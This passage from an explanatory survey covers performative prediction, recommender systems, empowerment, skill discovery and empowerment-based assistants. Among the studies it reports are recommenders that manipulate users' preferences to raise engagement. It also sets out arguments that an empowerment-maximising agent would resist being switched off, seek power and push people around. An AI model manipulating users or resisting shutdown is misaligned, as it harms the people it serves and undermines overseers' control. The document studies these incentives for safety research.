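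$$S(p_1,q) - S(p_2,q) = D(q\,\|\,p_2) - D(q\,\|\,p_1).$$

The entropy cancels, so neither forecaster gains by making the event easier for both to predict. But the first forecaster can still gain by moving the outcome away from its rival's forecast, unless the rival anticipates this. Oesterheld and colleagues show that in a prediction market where each trader has little weight, the forecast ends up close to a self-consistent one.

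In 2017, Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed having an oracle predict a world that its forecast can't influence. For example, the operators could keep a few randomly chosen forecasts unread and score only those. The oracle then couldn't raise its score by manipulating anyone, but its forecast for the bank would be the chance of a run if nobody reads the forecast. That number may no longer be accurate once the newspaper prints it.

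Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, instead use training that takes the outcome as given and adjusts only the forecast. In the charity example, an initial forecast of 0.9 produces a true chance of 0.74, so the next forecast is 0.74, then 0.644, and so on towards 0.5. This procedure reaches an honest forecast without steering towards a particular one. For the bank, however, the result depends on the starting point. Forecasts that start at 0.65 rise to 0.9, and those that start at 0.55 fall to 0.1, so a slightly lower first forecast can lead to a bank run. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that social events can always be predicted accurately and efficiently, however the predictions influence the data, but also shows that these accurate predictions are often undesirable.

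### Would a recommender make its users predictable?

A social media site forecasts what its users will click on and uses that forecast, usually without telling them, to decide what they see. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues in his book *Human Compatible* that an algorithm maximising clicks will not only learn what people like but also "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", because it can then show them items they are likely to click on. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. In a later statement to the US Senate, he described recommenders as gradually turning people into "more predictable consumers of content".

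The number of clicks is not an information measure, because swapping "click" and "no click" would leave every entropy unchanged but reverse the site's success. Making users more predictable helps such an algorithm only when it leads to more clicks. A user who never clicks, for example, is perfectly predictable but of no use to the site. Suppose a site shows one item at a time and a user clicks only if it suits her mood. If she is equally likely to want sport or politics, the site can get clicks at most half the time. If the site changes her tastes so that she wants politics 90% of the time, the entropy of her mood falls from 1 bit to 0.469 bits, and the site can get clicks 90% of the time. But if the site shows both items side by side, she always has something to click on, and making her more predictable gains the site nothing.

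A recommender scored on how accurately it forecasts clicks is rewarded more directly for having predictable users. If it is right 90% of the time about 100 of its users and 50% of the time about the other 100, its accuracy is 70%. If the second group leaves, its accuracy rises to 90%, although the site has lost half its audience.

### A learner that isn't supposed to look ahead

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied whether learning algorithms exploit such opportunities. They call a change in an algorithm's incoming data auto-induced if the algorithm causes it, and an incentive hidden if the algorithm behaves as though it weren't there.

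In their simplest test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, both with an average of zero, and its loss is the squared error. The intended solution is to predict zero for both. However, predicting more than 0.5 for one of them removes all the randomness from the other on the next step. If both have a variance of 1, predicting zero for both gives an average loss of 2 per step, while always predicting just over 0.5 for one gives about 1.25. Ordinary training almost never found this strategy, because each update reduces the current error without accounting for how the prediction affects the next step's randomness.

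The result changed when the researchers added population-based training, a standard method that runs several learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A learner that happens to predict more than 0.5 faces less randomness, so it does well and gets copied. With large populations, the learners often adopted the trick, even though the loss function was the same. In a second test, based on the prisoner's dilemma, a learner could sacrifice some reward now for more on the next step. The researchers set the learner to ignore future rewards, but Q-learning, a common algorithm, still learned to make the sacrifice in three of five runs without population-based training.

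Krueger and colleagues then built a toy news site. Its recommender predicts which type of article each visitor will click on and puts that type at the top of the page. Seeing an article increases a visitor's interest in its subject, and visitors uninterested in the top article become less likely to return. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed visitors' interests more and the mix of visitors faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of visitor was left. The researchers emphasise that they built these effects into the site, so the experiment shows only that the training method can strengthen them. The extra change appeared only when the recommender was more than 60% accurate.

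Their proposed remedy is to move learners between copies of the environment, so that when a learner makes one copy more predictable, another learner soon gets the benefit. This mostly worked in the two small tests but not on the news site.

### A recommender that plans ahead

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2022) tested a version closer to Russell's claim. In its simulation, a user's preferences are an angle and each item is a direction. The better the two match, the higher the engagement. Preferences start near 130 degrees and drift towards whatever users expect will be convenient, given what the recommender shows them. Users whose preferences are near 80 or 270 degrees choose less randomly, so the recommender can get more engagement from them.

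The researchers compared a short-sighted recommender with one that used reinforcement learning to plan ahead. They also calculated how much users would have valued the same items if their preferences had not changed, or had developed under random recommendations.

| Recommender | Engagement | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
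| Planning ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Planning ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Planning ahead increased engagement by 31% and drove nearly all users to one region of preferences. Judged by their initial preferences, the content they ended up consuming had about zero value to them. The short-sighted recommender pushed them the same way, but less strongly. This supports the logic of Russell's argument. However, Carroll and colleagues deliberately made some preferences more predictable than others, and they say they chose a setting in which the recommender would act on its incentive to manipulate. They don't claim that real users would respond the same way.

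When the recommender's objective also included the other two columns, as in the last row, users stayed much closer to where they would otherwise have been. Engagement fell by about 30%, to below the short-sighted recommender's level, though Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight. The penalty also applies to every unfamiliar change, whether or not it is harmful. A site that optimised only for people's initial preferences would have a reason to stop them from changing their minds, even in response to a good argument. Krueger and colleagues would prefer a system with no incentive either to change people's preferences or to preserve them.

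### Evidence from real platforms

*Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing…*, a 2021 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do what Russell describes, but doubts that existing ones do. It argues that changing people is hard, and that the benefit to a site might be tiny compared with showing them what they already like. The post also distinguishes changing what someone wants from showing her a channel she didn't know about, though both can make her next clicks easier to predict.

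A reply to the post cites a paper on Facebook's use of reinforcement learning to decide which notifications to send. Such a system could have the incentive Russell describes, depending on what it observes about its users, but the reply says it is unclear whether Facebook needed a system that planned ahead. Carroll and colleagues report growing interest in long-term optimisation, which could also create this incentive, including work by YouTube and Meta. They cite research in which changes to displayed content affected people's behaviour, moods, beliefs and preferences. This evidence does not establish that recommenders make people more predictable, much less that they caused a resurgence of fascism. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable or manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

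A site can become better at predicting its users without having made them more predictable. It may have collected more data about them, or its least predictable users may have left. A convincing experiment would randomly assign people to a recommender that plans ahead or one that doesn't, follow everyone, including those who leave, and test how predictable their choices are on items that neither recommender selected.

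## Rewarding an agent for its own control: empowerment and skill discovery

The agents described so far earn reward for what they observe, learn or predict. Empowerment rewards an agent for being somewhere its actions could make a difference, regardless of which action it then takes. In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, defined it as the capacity of the channel from the agent's actions to its own sensors:

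$$\mathcal{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\,S_n \mid s).$$

Here $s$ is the agent's current state, $A_1,\dots,A_n$ are its next $n$ actions, and $S_n$ is what its sensors show afterwards. Like any channel capacity, empowerment depends only on what the agent could do. *Active Inference* (Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a footballer with the ball in front of an open goal. She will certainly shoot, but her empowerment is still high because she could send the ball to many places.

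An agent can use empowerment to decide where to go. For each state it could move to next, it works out where different sequences of actions would lead, then moves to the state with the highest empowerment. *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation* (Tiomkin, Salge and Polani, 2025) stresses that the agent never carries out these sequences, which serve only to measure how much change it could cause.

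### Counting what the agent can reach

In a world without randomness, each sequence of actions leads to exactly one sensor reading. Then $H(S \mid A)$ is zero, and the mutual information equals $H(S)$, which is highest when the agent makes every reachable reading equally likely. Empowerment is therefore the logarithm of the number of readings the agent can reach. On an open grid, an agent that can step in four directions or stay put can reach $2n^2+2n+1$ cells in $n$ steps. It can reach 5 cells in one step, which gives an empowerment of 2.32 bits, and 61 cells in five steps, which gives 5.93 bits.

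Klyubin and colleagues then added a box to the grid, without telling the agent anything about boxes. If the agent can't move the box, the box blocks some paths, and five-step empowerment falls to as little as 5.86 bits nearby. If the agent can push the box and see where it is, empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can choose both where it goes and where the box ends up. If the agent can push the box but can't see it, the box adds nothing to empowerment. In a maze of 100 cells, ten-step empowerment ranged from 4.5 to 6.4 bits. It tended to be highest in the cells with the shortest average distance to the rest of the maze, though the agent had been told nothing about mazes either.

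Empowerment also gives an agent a reason to stay alive. If an agent's actions all have the same effect after a predator eats it, being eaten reduces its empowerment to zero, so it should avoid places where a predator could catch it. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, let agents rearrange a world of blocks similar to the game *Minecraft*. Agents with different bodies built different structures, each suited to what its builder could do, and they dealt with hazards in ways that kept them alive and let them reach more of the world.

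Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, argue for empowerment as a general motive by treating it as a proxy for being prepared, and being prepared as a proxy for an organism's chances of surviving and reproducing. They admit that the evidence for these links is not yet conclusive. As an example, they note that people would rather own a corkscrew than not, and can decide this without imagining every future in which they might want to open a bottle. They also present empowerment as a complement to curiosity, since an agent can keep seeking it when there is nothing left to learn. But an agent that already has high empowerment has no reason to explore, even if it knows little about its surroundings.

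### When noise reduces control

Writing the mutual information as

$$I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A)$$

separates two things that empowerment rewards. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, describes them as the variety of outcomes and how well the agent controls them. The minus sign gives the agent a reason to remove noise. Suppose it can switch a lamp on or off. A perfect switch has a capacity of 1 bit. If the switch does the opposite of what the agent wants one time in ten, $H(S \mid A)$ is 0.469 bits and the capacity is only 0.531 bits. The agent can regain the lost 0.469 bits by repairing the switch. If the switch works properly but a child in the room reverses it one time in ten, the agent can gain the same amount by getting the child to leave.

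However, noise lowers the capacity only if it makes the effects of different actions hard to tell apart. Each entropy in the table is calculated for the action distribution that achieves the capacity.

| What the agent can choose | $H(S)$ | $H(S \mid A)$ | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp on or off | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The same, but one time in ten the opposite happens | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| The same, but one time in ten the lamp flashes blue | 1.369 | 0.469 | 0.9 |
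| Whether to toss a copper coin or a silver one | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Which coin to use and which side lands up | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The two faulty lamps are equally unpredictable once the agent has acted, but the blue flash lowers empowerment by only 0.1 bits because nobody could mistake it for the result of a successful press. The coins are more random still, but choosing between them carries a full bit, because an observer who sees a copper coin knows which one the agent tossed, whichever side is up. Wilson and colleagues point out more generally that empowerment is highest when the possible results of different actions do not overlap, however many results each action has.

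An agent that minimises surprise, like those that froze particles and trapped a box, would have a reason to make the coins predictable. An agent rewarded for empowerment would gain nothing if every coin always landed heads, because it would still have only two distinguishable results to choose from. It would gain 1 bit by learning to choose which side landed up. It therefore has a reason to take control of random processes that it could learn to steer, but no general reason to make the world predictable.

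### What the measure leaves out

Empowerment counts every distinguishable outcome equally, including outcomes that are very bad for the agent. Wilson and colleagues use a simple maze with two arms. One arm, chosen at random, ends in cheese and the other in an electric shock. The agent can go left, go right or visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. Once it enters an arm, it can't leave.

At the start, the left and right arms are equally likely to hold cheese or a shock, so the agent has only two distinguishable choices, an arm or the cue, which gives it 1 bit of empowerment. If it goes straight into an arm, its empowerment drops to zero. If it visits the cue first, it can choose between cheese, shock and staying at the cue, which gives it $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits. This supports their view that learning about the world increases an agent's control over it. But some of that control is the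 ability to give itself a shock. If someone walled off the arm with the shock, the agent's empowerment would fall from 1.58 bits to 1.

The result also depends on what the agent observes. In a standard software version of the maze, observations include the agent's position, so going left and going right have distinguishable results from the start. Empowerment is then at its maximum before the agent visits the cue, and learning where the cheese is does not increase it. Wilson and colleagues suggest measuring empowerment only over observations that the agent has preferences about. This would fix the example, but someone would have to supply the preferences.

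Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, gives counterexamples to empowerment as a measure of control over the future. One concerns the number of steps $n$, which the designer has to pick. In some states, empowerment depends on whether $n$ is odd or even, however large $n$ gets. For example, suppose an agent starts in a hall with four doors, each leading to a room with no other exit, and must move at every step. After an odd number of steps it can be in any of the four rooms, so its empowerment is 2 bits, but after an even number it is always back in the hall, so its empowerment is zero.

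In Turner's other counterexample, two states have the same empowerment for every $n$, although one gives the agent more control over the route it takes. For example, a traveller can take a coast road or a mountain road, and then settles permanently in one of two cities. In one country, the coast road leads only to the northern city and the mountain road only to the southern one. In another, both roads lead to both cities. The traveller has 1 bit of empowerment in both countries after one or more steps, but only in the second can she choose the road and the city separately.

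Turner concedes that a modified version of empowerment could handle such cases, perhaps by measuring the capacity from actions to the whole course of events. The traveller would then have 1 bit in the first country and 2 bits in the second. Turner prefers his own measure, which refers to goals but not to any particular one. It is how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible reward functions.

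He also notes a weakness in his measure that empowerment can share. Some policy always buys the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that a person has the power to win. If the organisers have already drawn the number, the buyer's choice of ticket determines whether she wins, so a calculation from the true facts gives her 1 bit of empowerment. A calculation from her own beliefs gives zero, because all the tickets look the same to her. Wilson and colleagues call these objective and subjective empowerment. Subjective empowerment avoids the lottery problem, but it is high for an agent that wrongly believes it can pick winners.

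### Empowerment and power-seeking

Klyubin and colleagues based empowerment partly on the pursuit of money, status and power by people, states and chimpanzees, so it is not surprising that an agent maximising it might appear to seek power. The usual explanation for power-seeking is that control over resources helps an agent achieve almost any goal. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that it can also result directly from maximising empowerment. If two regions offer the same reward, an agent that values only reward may have no preference between them, but one that also values empowerment will prefer the region where it has more options.

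Hayashi and Takahashi extend this argument to Self-AIXI, a version of the ideal agent AIXI that learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through every possible plan. They show that the difference between its current policy and the best policy can be read as the error in an estimate of its empowerment. This error shrinks to zero as the agent learns. A smaller error makes the estimate more accurate, but it doesn't mean that the agent moves to states where its empowerment is higher. For that step, they rely on the usual explanation that getting more reward often requires more control. Their results, which they describe as primarily conceptual, include no experiments and assume unlimited computing power.

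An agent rewarded only for its empowerment has a reason to prevent being switched off, because that would reduce its empowerment to zero. The pushable box raised the agent's empowerment by up to 1.86 bits, and a person the agent could see and push around in the same way would raise it by the same amount. A person who moved unpredictably and got in the agent's way could lower its empowerment.

This incentive has limits. An agent that looks five steps ahead gains no empowerment from money it can't spend until next year. The logarithm also gives diminishing returns: going from one option to two adds 1 bit, but an agent with 1,000 options needs another 1,000 to gain the same amount. Neither limit makes the agent take into account the harm its control does to others. Some researchers have proposed that a machine should increase a person's empowerment instead of its own.

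### Plans that can't react, and policies that can

In the formula of Klyubin and colleagues, the agent chooses all $n$ actions in advance and carries them out without looking, which engineers call open-loop control. This restriction makes no difference in a world without randomness, but in a world with randomness the formula can greatly underestimate what an agent could do. A driver who had to plan every turn of the wheel before setting off, and then drive blindfolded, would have very little control over where the car ended up.

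Tiomkin and colleagues illustrate this with a narrow bridge over water. The bridge leads to a large open area where the agent would have many options. Wind sometimes pushes the agent in a random direction, and if it falls into the water it can do nothing more. Most plans made in advance end in the water, so open-loop empowerment decreases towards the middle of the bridge. An agent that always moves to higher empowerment therefore stays on the near side, although it could cross fairly safely by correcting its course after each gust.

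Their alternative, process empowerment, lets the imagined behaviour depend on what the agent sees along the way, which engineers call closed-loop control. Process empowerment rises steadily across the bridge, so the agent goes over. The two measures are equal without wind, and the gap between them grows as the wind strengthens.

Other experiments combined empowerment with a simple controller written for an easier problem. In a hallway, the controller only pushed the agent to the right, where a horseshoe-shaped obstacle could trap it. Without noise, both forms of empowerment steered the agent around the obstacle. When one move in five was random, only process empowerment did. On a racetrack, the controller sometimes steered the agent off the course. Process empowerment kept it on the track in most cases even when a quarter of its moves were random, while open-loop empowerment almost completely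 failed.

These were small grid worlds, and the calculation is expensive. An agent with five actions already has almost 10 million possible sequences of ten steps, and process empowerment has to consider reactions as well. It also measures something slightly different from control. Write $S_{\text{mid}}$ for everything the agent sees between its first action and the final outcome. Process empowerment is the largest value of

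$$I(A, S_{\text{mid}};\,S_n) = I(A;S_n) + I(S_{\text{mid}};S_n \mid A).$$

The last term measures how much the agent's earlier observations reveal about the outcome beyond what its actions reveal. Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge that this includes the influence of noise. Suppose a television switches to one of 16 channels at random and stays there, whatever the agent does. The agent can predict the last picture exactly from the first, so process empowerment is 4 bits, the same as if the agent could walk to any of 16 rooms. A place where chance events leave lasting traces can therefore score as well as a place that the agent controls.

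They suggest leaving the intermediate observations out of the comparison while still letting the agent react to them, but they do not yet have an efficient way to calculate the result. This version would also need care, because an agent could press button 7 whenever it saw channel 7, and its presses would then match the final picture perfectly without affecting it.

### Learning skills instead of choosing actions

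Another way to let an agent react is to measure the effects of whole behaviours instead of single actions. In skill discovery, a program gives the agent a label $z$, such as a number from 1 to 50, and the agent learns a different policy for each label. The label replaces the action in the mutual information, so the agent tries to maximise $I(Z;S)$.

Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016) introduced one such method in *Variational Intrinsic Control*. Each label selects a policy that can react to events, and the agent's score depends on how much the final state reveals about the label. Calculating this exactly is usually impractical, so the method trains a second network to guess the label. If $q(z \mid s)$ is the probability that the network gives to the label after seeing state $s$, then

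$$I(Z;S) \ge H(Z) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 q(z \mid s)\right].$$

The two sides differ by the average KL divergence between the correct probabilities and the network's. Training the network reduces this difference, while training the agent makes the label easier to guess. The method also estimates empowerment, since it searches for as many reliably distinguishable results as the agent can produce.

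Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity Is All You Need*, simplified the procedure. Their method, DIAYN, picks a label at random with equal probability and keeps it for the whole episode. After every step, the agent receives

$$r = \log_2 q(z \mid s) - \log_2 p(z).$$

With 50 skills, $p(z)$ is 0.02. If the network gives the agent's actual skill a probability of 0.02, the same as chance, the reward is zero. If it gives that skill a probability of one half, the reward is 4.64 bits, and if it gives a probability of 1, the reward is $\log_2 50$, or 5.64 bits. Fixing the probabilities of the labels helped, because when the program learned them as well, it ended up choosing only a handful of skills.

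Without any task reward, DIAYN taught a simulated two-legged runner to go forwards and backwards at different speeds, do flips and fall over. A four-legged robot learned to jump and to walk along various curves, but not in a straight line. In each of two simple control problems, including balancing a pendulum, some of the skills solved the task. The skills also served as building blocks for harder tasks, such as getting the runner over hurdles.

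### Fifty poses

The maximum score is 5.64 bits, because 50 equally likely labels contain no more information than that. A robot can reach it by walking to 50 different places or by standing still in 50 different poses. If the network can tell the poses apart, walking doesn't raise the score. It may even lower it, because DIAYN rewards every step, and 50 walks that start from the same point look alike at first. The poses don't have to differ much. If the robot's sensors are accurate to a tenth of a degree, 50 positions of one elbow within a range of 25 degrees are enough.

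DIAYN partly protects against this by also rewarding the agent for acting as randomly as it can while it carries out a skill. If the elbow shakes, neighbouring poses become hard to distinguish, so the skills need poses that are further apart. But a robot with many joints can still hold many distinguishable poses without taking a step.

In a navigation task for the four-legged robot, Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues gave the guessing network only the position of the robot's centre of mass. Different poses in the same place then earned almost no reward, so the robot had to move to make its skills distinguishable. This worked because the researchers already knew that position would matter for the task. For a robot that has to sort objects with its arm, the same restriction would remove most of the reward for the skills it needs.

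### What a set of skills can guarantee

An agent that maximises $I(Z;S)$ exactly may still not learn a skill that someone later needs. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2022) describes each policy by the share of time it spends in each state, then examines which policies such an agent learns when it chooses both the skills and how often to use them.

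Maximising the mutual information provably produces skills that are each the best policy for some reward function, but these skills do not include the best policy for every reward function. There are never more distinct skills than states. A world with ten states and four actions can have about a million policies that always take the same action in the same state, but the agent needs at most ten skills to maximise the mutual information.

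A small example shows how it can miss one. Suppose a robot can follow any of three routines, or mix them.

| Routine | Kitchen | Bedroom | Workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| B | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| C | 40% | 40% | 20% |

If the robot uses A and B equally often, its location gives 0.9 bits of information about which routine it is following. Using all three equally often lowers this to 0.61 bits, because C keeps the robot mostly in the same places as the other routines do. The maximum is 0.9 bits, which the robot reaches only by never using C. If its owner later wants it to spend as much time as possible in the workshop, the robot won't have learned C, the best routine for that.

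The paper also proves that these methods provide the best starting point for learning an unknown task, which is the average of the learned skills. This holds if an adversary chooses the task and the difficulty of adapting is measured by the KL divergence from the starting behaviour to the new one. In the example, the average spends 45% of the time in the kitchen, 45% in the bedroom and 10% in the workshop. The divergence from it is 0.9 bits for A and for B, and 0.06 bits for C. Any other starting point would be more than 0.9 bits from at least one routine. The guarantee depends on this measure of difficulty, however, and KL divergence may not capture everything that makes a change difficult for an actual learning algorithm.

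### Rewarding distance

Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, change the objective so that it matters how far apart the results of different skills are. Mutual information only depends on whether the results are distinguishable. METRA measures distance by the number of steps it takes to get from one state to another. It trains a network $\phi$ that turns each state into a short list of numbers, which can be thought of as a point on a map. States that can directly follow each other must be no more than one unit apart on this map. Each skill $z$ is a direction, and the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

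$$r = \bigl(\phi(s') - \phi(s)\bigr)\cdot z.$$

Over an episode, these rewards add up to the distance the agent has moved across the map in the chosen direction. If every pose is within five steps of the start, a pose can earn at most 5, while a walk of 200 steps can earn 200. Random noise also earns little. For example, if a television can change from any channel to any other in one step, all its pictures must be within one unit of each other on the map.

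METRA learned to move simulated four-legged and humanoid robots in many directions using only camera images. Park and colleagues report that no earlier method had done this without task rewards. But the change of objective may not explain all of the improvement. Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) argue in *Can a MISL Fly?* that mutual information can explain most of METRA's success, and they built a simpler method on that basis that performed about as well. Since 50 poses still reach the maximum mutual information, their method's success must depend on how it estimates and optimises that quantity.

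METRA's own objective has a different weakness, because the number of steps a change takes is a poor measure of its value. Suppose a robot stands next to a counter with one button that adds 1 to the display and another that subtracts 1. Getting from 0 to 200 takes 200 presses, so the robot can earn as much reward by counting up or down as by walking 200 steps east or west. Pressing a useful switch that is one step away can earn at most 1.

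## Rewarding an assistant for a person's control

A designer can also reward a machine for a person's empowerment instead of its own, so that the reward is higher when her actions make a bigger difference to what happens. The main attraction is that this doesn't require inferring what she wants. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, point out that inferring goals from behaviour is hard, because people act imperfectly, may not know their own goals and change their minds. An assistant that acts on a wrong guess can do harm. But someone who clears boxes out of a corridor helps the people who use it without knowing where they are going.

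Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani made an early proposal of this kind in 2017. It combines three rules based on empowerment, one of which keeps the human's empowerment high, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe it as a language-free stand-in for Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. In 2020, Yuqing Du and colleagues built an assistant called AvE (assistance via empowerment). Channel capacity takes a lot of computation to calculate, so AvE simulates random actions and measures how widely the final states vary. This is a reasonable substitute in a world without randomness, but in other worlds the measure also includes variation that the person doesn't cause.

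### Learning what her actions change

Myers and colleagues use a quantity that an assistant can learn from experience:

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{eff}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, I(A_t; S_+ \mid s_t)\right].$$

Here $A_t$ is the person's action at step $t$, $S_+$ is the state at a randomly chosen later time, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that gives less weight to the distant future. They call this effective empowerment because it measures the influence of the actions she actually takes, rather than the most influence she could have. If she always presses the same button on a remote control, her effective empowerment is zero, even though the remote's capacity has not changed.

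The assistant learns two predictions of the later state, one that uses the person's latest action and one that ignores it. It earns reward when the first prediction assigns a higher probability than the second to the state that followed. It therefore needs examples of the person's behaviour, but no theory of why she behaves that way.

In the first test, a simulated person walks to a target square on a grid while the assistant moves blocks. With two blocks, the new method eventually matched AvE, though it learned more slowly. With more blocks, it did much better than AvE, which did worse than an assistant that moved blocks at random. The second test used *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking game in which the assistant sees only images. Its partner was a program trained by imitation. The table gives the average score in three kitchens.

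| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the partner's reward | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method scored highest in all three, and in the cramped room, trying to infer the partner's reward was worse than acting at random. In the coordination ring, the assistant learned to wait until its partner put an onion in an empty pot and then add another, even though a second pot was already nearly full. An assistant rewarded only for serving meals might have filled that second pot first. Myers and colleagues explain that their assistant follows its partner's lead because this gives the partner's actions more effect. They have not tested the method with real people, and it assumes that the assistant can observe everything the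 person does.

### A guarantee and its conditions

Myers and colleagues also prove a link between effective empowerment and how well the person does by her own standards:

$$J \ge \frac{e}{\beta}\sqrt{\mathcal{E}_{\text{eff}}}.$$

$J$ is the reward she collects, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over all the goals she might have. $\beta$ measures how consistently she picks the better action, and is 0 if she acts at random. If $\beta$ is 10 and her effective empowerment is 1 nat (about 1.44 bits), her average reward is at least 0.27.

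The proof first shows that, over a long enough horizon, an observer can't learn more from the person's action about the distant future than about her goal. It then shows that the observer can learn about her goal only if she chooses differently for different goals, which she does only to the extent that she has something to gain. If her actions reveal a lot about the future, her reward must therefore be at least a certain amount. An assistant that raises empowerment raises this minimum, but her reward may still fall if it was well above the minimum to begin with.

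The assumptions matter more than the size of the bound. The theorem assumes that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over every state of the world, that every state always remains reachable, that she chooses her actions in light of how the assistant really behaves, and that nobody else is present. Myers and colleagues describe it as the first formal link between maximising empowerment and maximising reward, and it supports their approach where those assumptions hold. But an assistant in a home or an office would meet people who care about some things and not others, make choices they can't undo, misunderstand their devices and share the building with neighbours.

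### Seven switches and four rooms

People have few goals compared with the number of ways the world could be. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give the example that we care whether a room is clean, not where each particle of dust lies. They build a small world to show what an assistant might do if it doesn't know which details matter to people.

A person stands in a hall with four doors and wants to enter one of the rooms behind them. The hall also has a board with seven switches that do nothing except stay up or down. She has three steps, and a robot can either unlock the doors and freeze the switches, or lock the doors and free the switches.

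If the robot frees the switches, she can flip one of the seven or none at each step. That gives her 8 choices per step and $8^3 = 512$ distinguishable sequences of events over three steps, a capacity of 9 bits. If it unlocks the doors, she can enter one of four rooms at the first, second or third step, or stay in the hall throughout. That gives 13 sequences, or 3.70 bits.

| What the robot does | Capacity | Information about her goal | Chance that she reaches the room she wants |
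|---|---|---|---|
| Frees the switches | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| Unlocks the doors | 3.70 | 2 | 100% |

A robot that maximises capacity locks her in the hall with the switches. It would do the same if we counted only how things stand after the third step, as Klyubin and colleagues do, because there are 64 possible patterns of switches (6 bits) and only five possible places for her to be (2.32 bits). Fewer than seven switches would also be enough. If we count the whole course of events, even two have a capacity of 4.75 bits over three steps. With more switches or more time, the margin grows without limit.

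The third column measures what somebody watching would learn about which room she wanted. This is the mutual information between goal and events, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call it goal revelation. They prove that it lies between attainment and capacity:

$$B \le I(G;\xi) \le I(A\to\xi) \le \mathcal{E}.$$

Here $G$ is the person's goal, one of $N$ equally likely candidates, and $\xi$ is the whole course of events. The directed information $I(A\to\xi)$ counts only what her actions contribute to later events, not what she learns by watching them. $\mathcal{E}$ is the capacity when she can react to events as they happen.

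The right inequality holds because capacity is the maximum over all possible ways of acting, including her actual behaviour. The middle one holds because her goal affects the world only through her actions, so events can't contain more information about her goal than about her actions.

The inequality on the left starts from the chance that she gets what she wants. If she usually does, then an observer who guesses that she wanted whatever she got will usually be right. A result called Fano's inequality turns this into bits. If the guess is wrong with probability $x$ (and is no worse than picking at random), the observer's remaining uncertainty is at most

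$$h(x) + x\log_2(N-1),$$

where $h(x)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability $x$. When there are two goals and she attains either one 90% of the time, the remaining uncertainty is at most 0.469 bits. Events must therefore reveal at least 0.531 bits, and that is the value of $B$.

High attainment therefore requires high capacity, but a person can have high capacity and still have low attainment. In the hall with the switches, she has no use for any of the 9 bits of capacity. She could try to use the switches to signal which of the four rooms she wants, but that would take only 2 bits, and the other 7 would still be useless to her.

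Without useless switches, the measures agree much more closely. In the 1,000 random environments described earlier, where every outcome was a possible goal, capacity and goal revelation ranked the same state highest 57.8% of the time, and their average rank correlation was 0.751. The agreement weakened as the number of actions and outcomes grew. The theorem of Myers and colleagues avoids the problem in the same way, because its goals are spread evenly over all states, so every pattern of switches is as likely to matter as anything else.

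### When the buttons do the wrong thing

A designer could respond to the switches by rewarding goal revelation instead of capacity. The robot would then unlock the doors, because the doors reveal 2 bits about her goal and the switches reveal none. But goal revelation is a form of mutual information, so in the two-goal example of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues it stays at 0.9 bits even when the interface is rewired and she never gets what she wants. The floor $B$ falls from 0.531 bits to zero, because an observer who guesses that she wanted what she got is now always wrong.

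If she has one button for each goal, the capacity is also 0.9 bits before and after the change. An assistant that maximises either quantity has no reason to scramble her controls or to fix them. It might choose a scrambled interface over a working one because the scrambled one is slightly faster or less noisy.

Siddharth Reddy and colleagues encountered a version of this problem in 2022, while working on interfaces that learn to interpret a user's commands. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues report that Reddy's team noticed that randomly permuting the keys leaves the information between command and next state unchanged. Reddy's team therefore added a second term, the information between the situation and the user's command. The idea is that people become hesitant and erratic when an interface makes no sense to them, so their commands depend less regularly on the situation.

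This seems sensible if the user can see what is going wrong. But a touch typist who doesn't notice that her keyboard is French will type as regularly as ever, and every A will come out as a Q. The second term falls only once she notices and starts to hesitate. It may also rise again if she gets used to a bad layout. In that case she can use the interface, though learning it took some effort. The system could detect the problem immediately by checking whether she got the letter she wanted, but it would have to know which letter that was.

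### Other people as noise

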